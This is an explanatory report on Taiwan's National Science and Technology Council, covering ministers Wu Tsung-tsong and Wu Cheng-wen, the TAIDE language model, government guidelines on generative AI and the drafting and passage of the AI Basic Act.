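# Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council: its ministers and their AI priorities

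## What the council's minister can and cannot decide about AI

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) is the cabinet-level body in Taiwan that funds academic research, oversees the science parks and coordinates government-wide science spending. Since 14 January 2026 it has also been the "competent authority" for the AI Basic Act, a framework law of 20 articles, which means that the act names it as the body responsible for the law. The council's two heads, Wu Tsung-tsong (吳政忠), from July 2022 to May 2024, and Wu Cheng-wen (吳誠文), since then, have both used the English title of minister, but their powers over AI are narrower than the title suggests. The Executive Yuan (the cabinet) has to approve any bill they draft, and the Legislative Yuan (the parliament) can rewrite it. The agencies that already regulate banks and hospitals are responsible for the rules on AI in those sectors.

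### From ministry to council

The NSTC began work on 27 July 2022, when the government reorganized its Ministry of Science and Technology. The Taipei Times (2022) traced its origins to the National Long-Term Science Development Committee of 1959, which later became the National Science Council and, in 2014, a ministry that also had to connect academic research to industry. The 2022 change also brought in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to *Taiwan NSTC*, an English profile of the council.

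The change from ministry to council matters legally because, under the law on central agencies, the Executive Yuan sets up councils where it needs to integrate policy across departments. Legislators raised the permitted number of councils from eight to nine in December 2021 to make room for the NSTC, according to the explanatory note in the Legislative Yuan's *中央行政機關組織基準法* (2021). The NSTC's staffing table, *國家科學及技術委員會編制表* (2022), reserves the top post for a minister without portfolio, a cabinet member who has no department and heads the council in addition to that role. The Taipei Times took this to mean that the government wanted the head of the NSTC to steer resources across ministries. It also identified poor relations among the agencies as an obstacle, after years of competition for the same resources. The Ministry of Economic Affairs had long backed applied industrial research, and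 the National Development Council had moved into technology start-ups.

The premier recommends ministers and the president appoints them, without a vote in parliament. A minister who loses the confidence of either can therefore lose the post at once.

### Money, machines and guidelines

The minister's firmest powers concern research funding and facilities. The predecessor ministry's organization act, which Taiwan's Presidential Office published in 2014 as *科技部組織法*, covered national science policy, review of the government's science budget, support for academic research, the science parks and a national science and technology fund. On 27 July 2022 the NSTC took over the ministry's statutory powers over the parks, the National Applied Research Laboratories and the national synchrotron centre, as set out in the official list of transfers, *配合行政院組織改造以111年7月27日作為新機關組織調整生效日者之變更管轄機關法律條文表*. The laboratories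 matter most for AI because they run the National Center for High-performance Computing and its supercomputers.

The minister has influence over who judges AI research, but much less over the verdict on a given project. NSTC's *國家科學及技術委員會研究計畫審查機制及審查委員遴選作業要點* (2022) normally requires at least two specialists to assess each proposal in writing. A panel for the discipline then weighs their opinions and recommends a result. The council's department heads nominate the panel members and the conveners who lead each discipline, and the minister approves them for terms of up to three years.

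The minister has wider influence over the budget. On 15 July 2026 the NSTC's council meeting agreed a record science budget of NT$176.8 billion (about US$5.5 billion) for the whole government in 2027, according to CNA's *116年度科技預算1768億元創高 強化AI新十大建設* (2026). The council's own budget proposal for 2027 was NT$89.73 billion, as the Epoch Times reported in *AI算力、太空布局加碼 國科會預算近900億元* (2026). Even if all of the council's own budget counts towards the government-wide total, other agencies would spend at least NT$87 billion that the NSTC had first reviewed. This gives the minister leverage over colleagues, but the cabinet adopts the budget and the Legislative Yuan votes on it. Under the constitution, legislators may cut the government's spending plans but not add to them.

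The minister can also issue guidance without asking parliament. One example, which the NSTC inherited, is the AI Research and Development Guidelines. *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air*, by the Taiwan Association for Human Rights, dates them to 2019, when the minister was Chen Liang-gee, an electrical engineer. The guidelines set out three values (human-centredness, sustainability, and diversity and inclusion) and eight principles derived from them, including fairness, safety, privacy, explainability and people's control over AI systems. They address researchers and carry no penalties. Companies selling AI products and other ministries buying them could ignore the guidelines, so the government needed a statute to bind either group.

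### The route of a bill

A government bill in Taiwan passes through five stages. The minister whose agency drafts the bill is in charge of the first two, but others can overrule the minister from the third stage onwards.

1. **Agency draft.** The agency consults experts and interest groups and writes the text. Its minister chooses what goes in, what stays out and when the draft is ready. He can still lose the bill to a colleague. The NSTC drafted the AI Basic Act in 2024, and a year later the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) took over the legislative work, as the Ministry of Digital Affairs recounts in *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*.

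2. **Public notice.** The agency publishes the draft and invites comments, as the NSTC did for the AI bill on 15 July 2024. Comments do not bind the minister. They do tell him, and his opponents, where the resistance will come from.

3. **Executive Yuan review.** Officials from the ministries concerned go through the articles together, and the text then goes to the cabinet meeting. The stages can overlap: for the AI bill, the Executive Yuan had already called ministries together before the public notice. The premier chairs the cabinet meeting, in which ministers without portfolio sit as full members, as Wikipedia's *Executive Yuan* describes. The head of the NSTC therefore has a vote, but if the premier objects to what the majority wants, the premier decides. A draft that fails here never reaches parliament as a government bill.

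4. **Legislative Yuan readings.** At first reading the chamber normally refers the bill to a committee, which can hold hearings and propose changes. Legislators debate the articles one by one at second reading, and the third is mostly for correcting the wording. They can also table rival bills of their own on the same subject, and need no minister's consent to do so. The minister can argue, answer questions and visit party caucuses, but he has no vote. Wu Cheng-wen has had a harder time of it than his predecessor had for most of his term, because since February 2024 the opposition parties together have held more seats than the governing Democratic Progressive Party.

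5. **Promulgation.** The president signs the law and the premier countersigns, usually with the minister responsible. When President Tsai Ing-wen promulgated changes to Taiwan's basic law on science in June 2017, the names of Premier Lin Chuan and of Chen Liang-gee stood below hers in Taiwan's Presidential Office's 2017 order amending *科學技術基本法*. If the cabinet thinks a law unworkable it can, with the president's approval, ask the legislature to reconsider, and a majority of all legislators can then insist on the original text. A science minister may urge the premier to make that request but cannot make it himself.

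### Who else decides

The premier can divide AI work among the agencies under him as he likes. Cho Jung-tai did so before he took office. In April 2024, as premier-designate, he presented six future ministers, and the Taipei Times summarized what he expected of each in *Cho names new economics minister*. J.W. Kuo, at economic affairs, was to help drive key industries, including AI. Paul Liu, at the National Development Council, was to promote the existing programmes for building up an AI industry. Huang Yen-nun, at MODA, had expertise in AI and would look after information security and digital infrastructure. Wu Cheng-wen, at the NSTC, was to train the next generation of researchers and drive technological innovation; the summary of his task didn't mention AI. A newspaper's summary of a press conference is weak evidence of a premier's intentions, but it suggests that in the spring of 2024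 nobody thought AI policy belonged to the NSTC alone.

MODA has the strongest competing claim. Its organization act, which Taiwan's Presidential Office published in 2022 as *數位發展部組織法*, covers digital policy and the drafting of related rules, the digital industries, cybersecurity, and the government's use of data. Nearly any AI law touches all four. The National Development Council resembles the NSTC more closely. It plans, reviews and allocates resources across government, including for regulatory reform, and its organization act likewise makes its head a minister without portfolio. Yeh Chun-hsien now holds that post, according to Taiwan's Presidential Office. He and Wu Cheng-wen have equal rank and overlapping mandates to coordinate, so their disagreements go to the premier.

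Article 2 of the AI Basic Act (*人工智慧基本法*), which Taiwan's Presidential Office published in 2026, makes the NSTC the central competent authority but leaves matters within another regulator's remit to that regulator. The Financial Supervisory Commission, for example, remains responsible for banks and insurers, and the Ministry of Health and Welfare for medical devices. MODA writes the risk classification framework, which sorts uses of AI by how dangerous they are, and the regulators base their own rules on it. Until a gap in existing law is filled, the regulator in charge has to consult the NSTC on how to interpret the act. The NSTC also serves as secretariat to the National AI Strategy Special Committee, which the premier convenes.

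For example, if a hospital wants to use an AI system to read scans, the health ministry decides whether the system can go on the market as a medical device. The NSTC's minister may have funded the research and computing time behind the system, and his officials may have a view on what the AI Basic Act requires, but he does not make that decision.

### The two ministers

Wu Tsung-tsong, born in 1955, had spent much of his career in or near government by the time he led the NSTC. He studied civil engineering at National Taiwan University, took a doctorate in theoretical and applied mechanics at Cornell and returned to Taipei as a professor, according to *CV Wu TSUNG TSONG Minister of Science and Technology Taiwan*, which Austria's education ministry (BMBWF) published in 2021. He was deputy minister of the old National Science Council from January 2006 to May 2008, and he also chaired the Industrial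 Technology Research Institute, Taiwan's main laboratory for applied industrial research. From May 2016 to May 2020 he was a minister without portfolio. He became minister of science and technology on 20 May 2020, then headed the NSTC from 27 July 2022, when it replaced the ministry, until 20 May 2024. He served under Premiers Su Tseng-chang and Chen Chien-jen.

So he knew the system well, and had already done the coordinating job that the new council was meant to strengthen. AI was not yet a top priority at the council's inauguration, four months before ChatGPT came out. The Taipei Times listed precision healthcare, smart medical care, electric vehicles and space among the key sectors he named there.

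Wu Cheng-wen took over as minister on 20 May 2024, when Cho Jung-tai's cabinet took office under the new president, Lai Ching-te. Born in Tainan in 1958, Wu specializes in computer hardware. He earned his doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with a 1987 thesis on the computer-aided design of digital filters and ways of testing logic circuits. Cho credited him with significant contributions to the semiconductor industry. Before joining the cabinet, he had been president of the Southern Taiwan University of Science and Technology since 2023. His background is closer than Wu Tsung-tsong's to the chips that AI runs on, though neither man built his reputation in machine learning.

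Wu Cheng-wen was still in office in early December 2026. In July, the Taiwan Foreign Correspondents' Club (2026) had announced a briefing with him as NSTC minister and minister without portfolio. Talk of a reshuffle began after the local elections of 28 November (Chhabra, Remžová and colleagues, *Examining Taiwan's 2026 nine-in-one local elections*, 2026). Two days after the vote, reporters asked the Executive Yuan's secretary-general, Chang Tun-han, about rumours of a small reshuffle. He declined to comment, saying that appointments were the president's business (謝, *傳卓內閣將小改組*, 2026). On 1 December, Cho said there had been no in-depth discussion of a reshuffle. SETN's *九合一選後是否啟動內閣改組* (2026) reported his answer, along with speculation about changes around the Lunar New Year in February 2027. It named Chen Chi-mai, the outgoing mayor of Kaohsiung, and the legislator Puma Shen as possible newcomers,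 but did not link either of them to the NSTC.

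## Wu Tsung-tsong: rules for officials, a public language model and a promised law

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By February 2023, Wu Tsung-tsong's council had announced that it would develop a Taiwanese language model. That summer it published draft rules on AI for civil servants and said it was drafting a basic law on AI. The rules took effect on 1 September 2023, and the model became available to the public in April 2024. When Wu left office five weeks later, the government had still not presented a draft of the law.

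### A plan for industry

The wider programme of those years was the Taiwan AI Action Plan 2.0, which the Executive Yuan approved in 2023 and runs until 2026. It covers five areas: training more specialists, developing technology and industry, improving operating conditions for AI firms, raising Taiwan's international influence, and responding to social and cultural questions. The last is the clearest addition to the first plan, which ran from 2018 to 2021, judging by the lists in 熊 (2024), *淺談當前人工智慧發展的若干重要法律議題及法制展望*, a lawyer's review of AI law in Taiwan.

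The plan's main purpose was economic. 王 (2025), in *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程*, an NSTC official's report on a trip to Amsterdam, describes a plan to upgrade the whole economy, starting with industry, by deepening Taiwan's AI technology, building up AI companies and getting other companies to use their products. In April 2023 the Ministry of Digital Affairs told legislators that it was following the NSTC's plan by helping smaller firms adopt AI and by developing standards and a testing environment. The plan also included legal work on AI in general and on its use in medicine, transport and finance.

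Taiwan News, citing the newspaper UDN, reported spending of up to NT$17.4 billion (US$556 million) on AI expertise and research through 2026, including NT$230 million for the language model. The article does not name the action plan, but the plan also ends in 2026. If both sums are right, the language model, which brought Wu Tsung-tsong the most attention, accounted for little more than 1 per cent of the money.

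### Rules for civil servants

The need for rules arose in local government. Several cities and counties announced in 2023 that they would use ChatGPT to serve residents, and Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, told reporters that the NSTC was compiling guidelines for government agencies, as Shan reported in *Science council working on AI guide*.

Wu Tsung-tsong presented the draft on 18 July 2023. According to the Taipei Times, he said AI chatbots had matured so much that they would greatly affect society and culture. He said agencies had to start planning guidelines and laws because legal disputes and ethical problems had already appeared. The public could comment until 28 July (Focus Taiwan, *Consultation on public sector generative AI use open until July 28*, 2023). The cabinet adopted the guidelines on 31 August, and they took effect the next day.

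The central rule is that the official in charge of a task makes the final judgement on anything an AI system produces. Officials must write classified documents themselves. They may not give a chatbot personal data or confidential information, or ask it questions that might touch on either. An agency that runs a closed model on its own premises can use it for more sensitive work once it has confirmed the system is secure. Officials may not base a decision solely on unverified output, and agencies should disclose their use of AI where appropriate. An official answering a citizen's complaint could ask ChatGPT to make a reply more polite, but could not paste in the complainant's name and case history, and would have to check the result before sending it.

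The guidelines' Chinese title calls them "reference guidelines", and 熊 classes them, with the government's other AI policies of the time, as closer to policy or administrative guidance than to law. Premier Chen Chien-jen nevertheless backed them at the cabinet meeting by directing every ministry to set its own rules or internal measures, as the Executive Yuan recorded in *Cabinet approves draft guidelines for use of generative AI* (2023). Contractors also have to follow the guidelines when they work for the government, but a company with no government business could ignore them.

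Chen's instruction had no published deadline. In May 2026 his successor, Cho Jung-tai, gave agencies until July to complete AI risk assessments and a year to issue internal rules, according to *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee* (Chung, 2026). The need for a deadline nearly three years later suggests that agencies had complied unevenly with the first request.

### A model that knew Taiwan

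The language model, called the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE), was a more ambitious project. It began in April 2023 to give Taiwan a model that wrote in Traditional Chinese and understood local references. The NSTC later estimated that text in simplified characters, the form used in China, made up no more than 2 per cent of OpenAI's training data, and text in Traditional characters less than 0.1 per cent. A model trained on this mixture can write fluently in Chinese but use vocabulary and assumptions from China. Tsai Tzong-han, who led the work on TAIDE, feared that local culture would disappear if everyone relied on one American product. He also said, in an interview that the Taiwan FactCheck Center published as *台版ChatGPT「TAIDE」為何重要*, that government offices needed a local model because they could not send their internal data to a foreign service.

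Wu Tsung-tsong said in March 2024 that the government wanted a reliable model on which companies could build their own products, not a "Taiwanese version of ChatGPT" (Chuang and Chen, *Taiwan develops AI model matching GPT 3.5, geared towards enterprise use*). He had told a press conference in June 2023 that agencies and firms would be able to choose a version to suit their needs and computing power (National Science and Technology Council, *Industry, government and academia gathered to witness the release of the preliminary*, 2023).

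The team built TAIDE by adapting LLaMA, a model from the American company Meta. According to National Taiwan University's *TAIDE*, the team added 24,720 Chinese characters and common words to the vocabulary, which allows a model to handle a Traditional Chinese word as one unit instead of several fragments. The team trained the model further on Taiwanese text, then fine-tuned it for conversation and for five tasks: writing articles, writing letters, summarizing, translating from English to Chinese, and translating from Chinese to English. University professors led this work. The National Center for High-performance Computing supplied the machines, another institute under the NSTC gathered the text, and MODA was to evaluate the results.

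Reports of the cost differ by a factor of about ten. The Taipei Times (2023) quoted Wu Tsung-tsong as giving a budget of NT$2 billion to NT$3 billion and calling it small by international standards, while Taiwan News reported NT$230 million. Chinese speakers count large sums in units of 100 million, so the higher figure may well be a mistranslation of NT$200 million to NT$300 million.

The first version, with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), was ready for demonstration on 14 June 2023. The council promised a commercial release by the end of that year but did not make one until 15 April 2024. More than 6,000 people downloaded the model in under half a month. In March 2024, a year after OpenAI released GPT-4, Wu Tsung-tsong said that a larger version, with 13 billion parameters, was approaching the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original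 ChatGPT.

Adapting Meta's model saved money because Meta had already paid for the largest round of training, but it left TAIDE dependent on Meta's release schedule. Llama 3 came out four days after TAIDE's public release, and users immediately asked for a version based on it. The team built one in four days and published it on 29 April, according to the National Center for High-Performance Computing's *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024). At a presentation on 3 May, shortly before he left office, Wu Tsung-tsong thanked the team and said the council would keep the model up to date.

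### The Academia Sinica model

In October 2023, while TAIDE was still in development, Taiwan's national academy, Academia Sinica, withdrew a trial version of another Taiwanese model, CKIP-LLaMA-2-7b. It did so after users asked the model when National Day was and it gave China's date, 1 October, instead of Taiwan's, 10 October. Users also reported that it gave China's national anthem as Taiwan's, and it named Xi Jinping as Taiwan's leader.

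Ting and Chung (2023) reported in *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* that Academia Sinica said the model was the partial result of individual researchers' work, not an official product, and had nothing to do with TAIDE. The researcher in charge said the model was not designed for such questions, and that generative AI was prone to "hallucinations", or confident false answers. Much of the training text was Taiwanese: Wikipedia articles in Traditional characters and abstracts of local theses. But the researchers had also used the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist, a collection of instructions and answers. Radio Free Asia reported in *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* that the model was trained on data converted from Chinese sources.

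Lee Yuh-jye, an Academia Sinica researcher and TAIDE's chief convener, blamed material from China that had reached the model through Llama 2. He took the episode as proof that Taiwan needed a domestic model, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. His argument is weakened by the fact that the first public TAIDE models also used Llama 2. Building a model in Taiwan did not in itself provide protection, and a lot depended on the text that the developers added. Eric Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Artificial Intelligence Association, said in the same article that developers could convert Simplified text into Traditional characters, or exclude material from China altogether and risk having too little data, which might make the hallucinations worse.

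### Fifty-eight datasets

The incident prompted an inquiry by the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates official conduct. Its April 2025 report dealt mainly with the shortage of Traditional Chinese text. The investigators found that TAIDE had only 58 training datasets from the public sector, 13 of them from government periodicals. Only two datasets were complete on the government's open data platform: a finance ministry dictionary and information on sights from Tainan's tourism website. The platform had either nothing for the others or only links, titles or incomplete text.

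Copyright explains part of this. In June 2023 Taiwan's intellectual property office advised that developers who copy protected works to train AI need the owners' consent, unless the copying counts as fair use. The TAIDE team chose to ask each owner for permission. Even government websites were difficult, because outside contractors often held the rights to the text. Of 186 official sites MODA checked, four had waived copyright entirely. The state-funded Central News Agency asked TAIDE for payment, while ETtoday, a private news site, offered its articles free.

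The Control Yuan faulted MODA for neglecting data governance, which the law assigns to it, and the Executive Yuan for failing to coordinate and supervise the ministries. MODA replied that the platform existed to list data for general use, not to collect it for particular projects. MODA had also offered the TAIDE team about 1,692 datasets after a meeting in August 2023. The team used none of them, MODA never learned why, and the investigators criticized the NSTC for giving MODA so little feedback. The NSTC pointed out that most open government data consisted of statistics and lists, which are poor material for teaching a model to write.

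The number of datasets is a poor guide to how much text they contain, and TAIDE also had private sources. Still, the inquiry showed the limits of what a minister could do with money and machines alone. Wu Tsung-tsong could pay engineers and provide computing time, but he had no power to make other agencies hand over their text.

TAIDE has continued on a small scale since he left. It had six full-time engineers in its first phase and two in its second. In the NSTC's tests, the version with eight billion parameters performed almost as well as a Meta model nearly nine times its size, but only on the five tasks for which the team had tuned it. MODA provided computing power to 60 companies in 2024, and 22 of them chose to build on TAIDE. Downloads had passed 170,000 by February 2025, when the computing centre warned that cuts to the NSTC's budget would affect the work (Radio Taiwan International,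 *Taiwan’s version of ChatGPT “TAIDE” downloaded over 170,000 times*, 2025). The team then moved from Meta's models to Google's Gemma 3, and TAIDE's *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline* lists releases in August 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026 the NSTC overcame earlier doubts about the project and set up a task force for a multimodal model, which handles images or sound as well as text (Chuang, *NSTC forms task force to lead Taiwan's multimodal AI foundation model development*).

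### The law that missed September

The basic law made less progress than the guidelines or the model. In April 2023 a cabinet group of three ministers without portfolio, responsible for law, the economy and technology, told every ministry to review its policies and rules on AI. By late May the press was reporting that a draft could appear in September. In July Vice Premier Cheng Wen-tsan also said that the bill would be ready for the legislature in September, and that it would address AI's threat to personal information. According to the Taipei Times, the NSTC said that the bill would define AI and cover privacy, data governance, risk controls, ethics and the promotion of industry. Ministries were still discussing which of them should enforce it.

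Wu Tsung-tsong confirmed on 18 July that work on the draft was under way, but the report of his remarks gives no date for it. Six weeks later, on the day the cabinet adopted the guidelines, his deputy, Lin Minn-tsong, abandoned the September target. Lin said there was no timeline for the law because drafting depended on how AI developed in Taiwan and abroad (Taipei Times, 2023). AI would keep developing, so this reason could justify waiting indefinitely. The unsettled question of enforcement may have mattered as much, although Lin did not mention it.

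Wu Tsung-tsong had sounded more urgent than his deputy about timing. He said the problems had arrived, so the government had to start planning both guidelines and laws. He said less about how strict a law should be. The guidelines he presented suggest a light approach, because they set common principles for the whole government and left the details to each agency. But they covered the government's own staff, and he might not have treated companies the same way.

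The delay mattered because the legislature's term ended on 31 January 2024, and any bill it had not passed by then lapsed. Meanwhile, legislators proposed their own AI bills. The Taiwan People's Party, a small opposition party, did so in December 2023. Members of the Kuomintang, the largest opposition party, followed in March 2024, days after the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act. One of the Kuomintang members told a news conference that Taiwan needed a legal basis for AI with its own characteristics, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

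Wu Tsung-tsong left office without publishing a draft. MODA's later history of the act dates the start of planning to 2024 and leaves out his year of preparation. Three days after Wu Tsung-tsong left, Wu Cheng-wen told legislators he hoped to have a cabinet bill by the end of October.

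## Wu Cheng-wen and the making of the AI Basic Act

On 23 May 2024 Wu Cheng-wen gave legislators a target of the end of October for the draft AI Basic Act, and he hoped the cabinet would have approved a bill by then. His council sent its draft to the Executive Yuan on 22 October, but the cabinet did not approve a bill until 28 August 2025. By then the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) had taken charge of the text. In December 2025 opposition legislators made the NSTC responsible for the law after all, over the governing party's objections.

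### The council's draft

The NSTC published its draft on 15 July 2024, eight weeks after Wu Cheng-wen took office, and accepted comments until 13 September. Shan reports in *NSTC proposes draft act to manage AI development* that the council had talked to industry leaders, university deans and officials beforehand. The draft had 18 articles, as the Taipei law firm TIPLO noted in *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act* (2024).

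Most of the draft's articles set tasks for the government, which was to fund AI, teach people about it, open up public data, help workers who lost their jobs to it, and assess the risks when its own agencies used it. The draft set no direct rules for companies. Tseng and Huang, in *NSTC announced the draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, compared it to Taiwan's basic acts on road traffic safety and on science, which also set tasks for the government.

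The council took its seven principles from abroad, and the American law firm K&L Gates traced their sources in *Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council Has Published the Draft Bill* (2024). Sustainable development came from the code of conduct of the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative, and human autonomy from an OECD recommendation. The principles on privacy, safety and fairness drew on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The transparency principle drew on the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, and the accountability principle on a Singaporean framework for generative AI. All of these sources were voluntary. The EU's AI Act, which is binding and carries fines, was already available as a model, but the council borrowed little from it beyond the idea of sorting AI by risk.

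The draft named no competent authority, but it did give the NSTC one role. Where existing law did not cover an issue, the regulators of each industry were to work out with the council how the act applied. K&L Gates could not tell whether the government meant to create a new AI agency or give the job to an existing one.

### The bill goes to MODA

On 26 February 2025, four months after receiving the draft, the Executive Yuan told MODA to take over the legislative work and the later interpretation of the articles. Chang Chung-hsin, who teaches law at Soochow University and used to work at Taiwan's intellectual property office, gives the reasons in a law journal article, *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (2026). In his account, the cabinet considered that AI affected national security and people's rights, especially in high-risk uses, and that MODA was already responsible for risk management and data governance.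 The transfer made some sense because the NSTC's draft had already left the risk classification framework to MODA, so one ministry would now write both the law and the framework.

The transfer did not quickly produce a bill. In March, the trade newspaper DIGITIMES ran an article by Chuang and Ke titled *Has Taiwan's AI Basic Act stalled again?* The headline also included the NSTC's position that the new law would not designate a competent authority.

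Legislators began holding hearings on their own bills in April, without waiting for the cabinet's. On 11 June, members of the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) asked MODA to submit the cabinet's version by 15 July, but MODA missed that date. Huang Yen-nun, then the digital minister, told legislators that his ministry had amended parts of the NSTC's draft after two meetings and that the text was in legal review at the Executive Yuan, according to 吳承諦 of the financial news site 鉅亨網.

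Two committees finished their first review on 4 August without a cabinet bill to consider. According to the Taipei Times, they agreed on the title and three provisions: the government's duty to promote AI, incentives for industry, and a system for sharing data to train AI. They left the rest to negotiations between the parties. Ko Chih-en, a legislator from the opposition Kuomintang, had heard that ministries were still negotiating, and said, "I don't buy it." She complained that the government had first presented a draft in 2019. According to Chang's history, however, a group of legislators led by Hsu Yu-jen (許毓仁) proposed that year's bill. The government first promised a bill in 2023, so its own delay was closer to two years than six.

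The cabinet approved its bill on 28 August 2025 and asked the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) to win over the parties. MODA says it visited legislators to discuss their proposals. According to TIPLO's *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025), the cabinet's bill still named no competent authority, but it moved the job of helping to interpret the act from the NSTC to "the central digital authority" (MODA). Wu Cheng-wen's council, which had already lost the job of drafting the act, would therefore lose its only continuing role in it.

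### From draft to law

The Legislative Yuan passed the act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. Legislators kept the basic design of the NSTC's draft but made several important changes to its wording.

| | NSTC draft, July 2024 | Act in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | A "machine-based system" that operates autonomously and uses machine learning and algorithms | Nearly the same, without "machine-based" (Article 3) |
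| Principles | Seven | The same seven (Article 4) |
| Risk classification | MODA writes a framework; sector regulators "may" set standards based on it | MODA writes a framework; sector regulators "shall" set rules based on it, as risk management requires (Article 16) |
| Liability | The government sets liability rules according to risk; work before application is exempt | The government sets liability rules for high-risk uses; the exemption ends at real-world testing (Article 17) |
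| Penalties | None | None |
| Competent authority | None; the NSTC helps interpret the act | The NSTC, which also helps interpret the act (Articles 2 and 18) |
| Deadline for revising other laws | None | Two years (Article 18) |

The definition in the Chinese text from Taiwan's Presidential Office covers "a system capable of operating autonomously" whose predictions, content, recommendations or decisions affect a physical or virtual environment. The Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese group that campaigns on the courts and the rule of law, had complained that the 2024 draft did not define "autonomous operation", "machine learning" or "algorithm", and the final act doesn't define them either. Read literally, the definition excludes programs that follow rules written by hand, because it requires the system to use machine learning.

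The foundation had more success on liability, or at least the final text addresses its concern. It had warned that under the draft a company could avoid responsibility by saying that its product was still in testing or training. Article 17 keeps an exemption for research, but excludes "testing in a real environment" and products or services built on the research. A company trying out a delivery robot in its laboratory would be exempt from any liability rules the government makes under the article, but would lose that exemption once the robot was on a public pavement.

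The change from "may" to "shall" on risk partly addresses another of the foundation's complaints. Regulators must write rules, but only "as needed", so a regulator that sees no need for them can wait.

A bill by the Kuomintang's Wan Mei-ling and 17 others would have made the protection of intellectual property an eighth principle, but the legislature did not adopt that provision. Chang takes the omission as a sign of worry that copyright might hold back AI. The act mentions intellectual property only in Article 13, which requires the government to ensure that training data and AI output protect it.

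The act contains no fines and no procedure for banning a use of AI, so regulators have to rely on other laws. Article 5 requires the government to prevent uses of AI that break existing law, for example by harming people's lives, freedom or property, or by discriminating or misleading. Article 16 requires regulators to restrict or ban such uses "in accordance with law". Because the act has no penalties of its own, Chang classes it as "soft law", closer to the approach of Japan or Singapore than to that of the EU or South Korea. He considers the lack of penalties a flaw, but he objects more to the act's failure to say what rights people have when AI affects them.

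### Why legislators chose the NSTC

DPP legislators argued against naming the NSTC as the competent authority because basic laws in Taiwan traditionally don't specify one, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025). Chang gives the same reason for the government's draft not naming an authority. In *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*, Chuang and Kuo also noted the practical objection that choosing an authority early could make it harder to change the division of work later.

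The Judicial Reform Foundation had argued the opposite in 2024, saying that a basic law should at least set out who is responsible and by when, because otherwise nobody has a duty to check on progress. Legislators met a similar problem in committee in August 2025, when the Kuomintang's Huang Chien-hao asked officials about personal data. They said they could only "assist", because the agency responsible for the Personal Data Protection Act had no authority beyond that law. Huang called this a dereliction of duty. A named authority gives parliament one agency to question when the others say that AI is not their job, which is probably part of what the opposition wanted.

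Chang lists six legislators' bills that named the NSTC rather than MODA. Ko Ju-chun of the Kuomintang, who chaired the August meeting, proposed one of them with 36 colleagues. The council had written the government's first draft, so it was a natural choice for anyone working from that text. The Kuomintang may also have had little wish to reward MODA, which had just missed the July deadline. Neither is on record as the deciding reason. The Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party had enough votes to pass the provision, and it passed.

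The draft that the NSTC published under Wu Cheng-wen named no authority, and in March 2025 the council was still saying that the law would not designate one. The council ended up with a responsibility that its draft had avoided. Chuang and Kuo write that both the NSTC and MODA called certain provisions inadvisable during the committee stage, but they do not quote Wu. There is therefore no good basis for saying that he personally fought the change.

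The opposition also won the argument over the National AI Strategy Special Committee. Bills by Ko Ju-chun and Hsu Yu-chen proposed the committee, which would include ministers, local leaders, experts and industry representatives under the premier. The Executive Yuan replied that it could handle an AI emergency through existing channels. It already held meetings on digital law under three ministers without portfolio, with separate groups for AI, personal data, data innovation and digital services. Chuang and Kuo reported that critics feared the new committee would duplicate this work, but Chang expects it to take over some of the meetings' functions.

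### What the NSTC and MODA each do

Article 2 makes the NSTC the "central competent authority" but leaves other regulators in charge of their own fields, which cover most uses of AI outside research. The council's main jobs are therefore interpreting the act and providing the secretariat for the premier's committee. The cabinet's bill had moved interpretation from the NSTC to MODA, but it returned to the NSTC because Article 18 assigns it to the central competent authority.

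The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) has more concrete tasks. Its *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* lists the risk classification framework, tools for testing AI systems, and arrangements for sharing data. MODA says it sent a draft of the framework to the Executive Yuan in March 2026. It published version 1.0 on 7 July as *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026).

The framework lists 20 types of risk in three groups: flaws in the AI system itself, problems in how people use it, and wider effects on society and the environment. They include security holes, discrimination, AI agents that exceed their authority, and the loss of human autonomy. Wu Cheng-wen stressed the principle of human autonomy in September 2026, according to 台灣大紀元's *降低AI風險 國科會：著重人類自主* (2026).

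Regulators apply the framework in four steps. For example, the Financial Supervisory Commission might want to regulate software that decides who gets a bank loan.

1. **Inventory.** The commission records what the software is for, which AI techniques it uses, and who builds it, runs it and feels its effects.

2. **Identification.** It checks the software against the 20 types of risk. Opaque decisions and unfair treatment of particular groups would be obvious candidates.

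3. **Assessment.** It asks whether the software could cause serious harm to national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. At this step it must ignore the protection that existing banking rules provide. The framework's own examples of serious harm include a poor credit rating that a customer cannot challenge or get anyone to explain. If the commission finds that serious harm is possible, the use is high-risk.

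4. **Response.** Now the commission looks at existing rules and fills the gaps. It can encourage a voluntary code, require companies to disclose their use of AI, or insist on approval in advance. A high-risk use must carry warnings, and the commission must settle who is liable and how victims get compensation.

The third step makes it harder for a regulator to avoid the high-risk label by pointing to its existing rules. But the framework leans towards industry. It puts support and guidance first, and directs regulators to count what the country would lose by not adopting AI. It excludes military systems and, as Tseng and Cheng point out in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*, does not directly bind AI applications outside government. The bank would have no new duty until the commission wrote a rule.

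The NSTC has no step of its own in this procedure. The commission would have to consult it only if existing law left a gap and the question concerned the AI Basic Act's meaning. Regulators must consult MODA before they require warning labels, but the act does not let MODA or the NSTC overrule a regulator that decides a use is not high-risk, so two regulators could classify similar software differently. The premier's committee has general oversight of AI policy, so such a dispute would probably end up with the premier.

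### The critics and the replies

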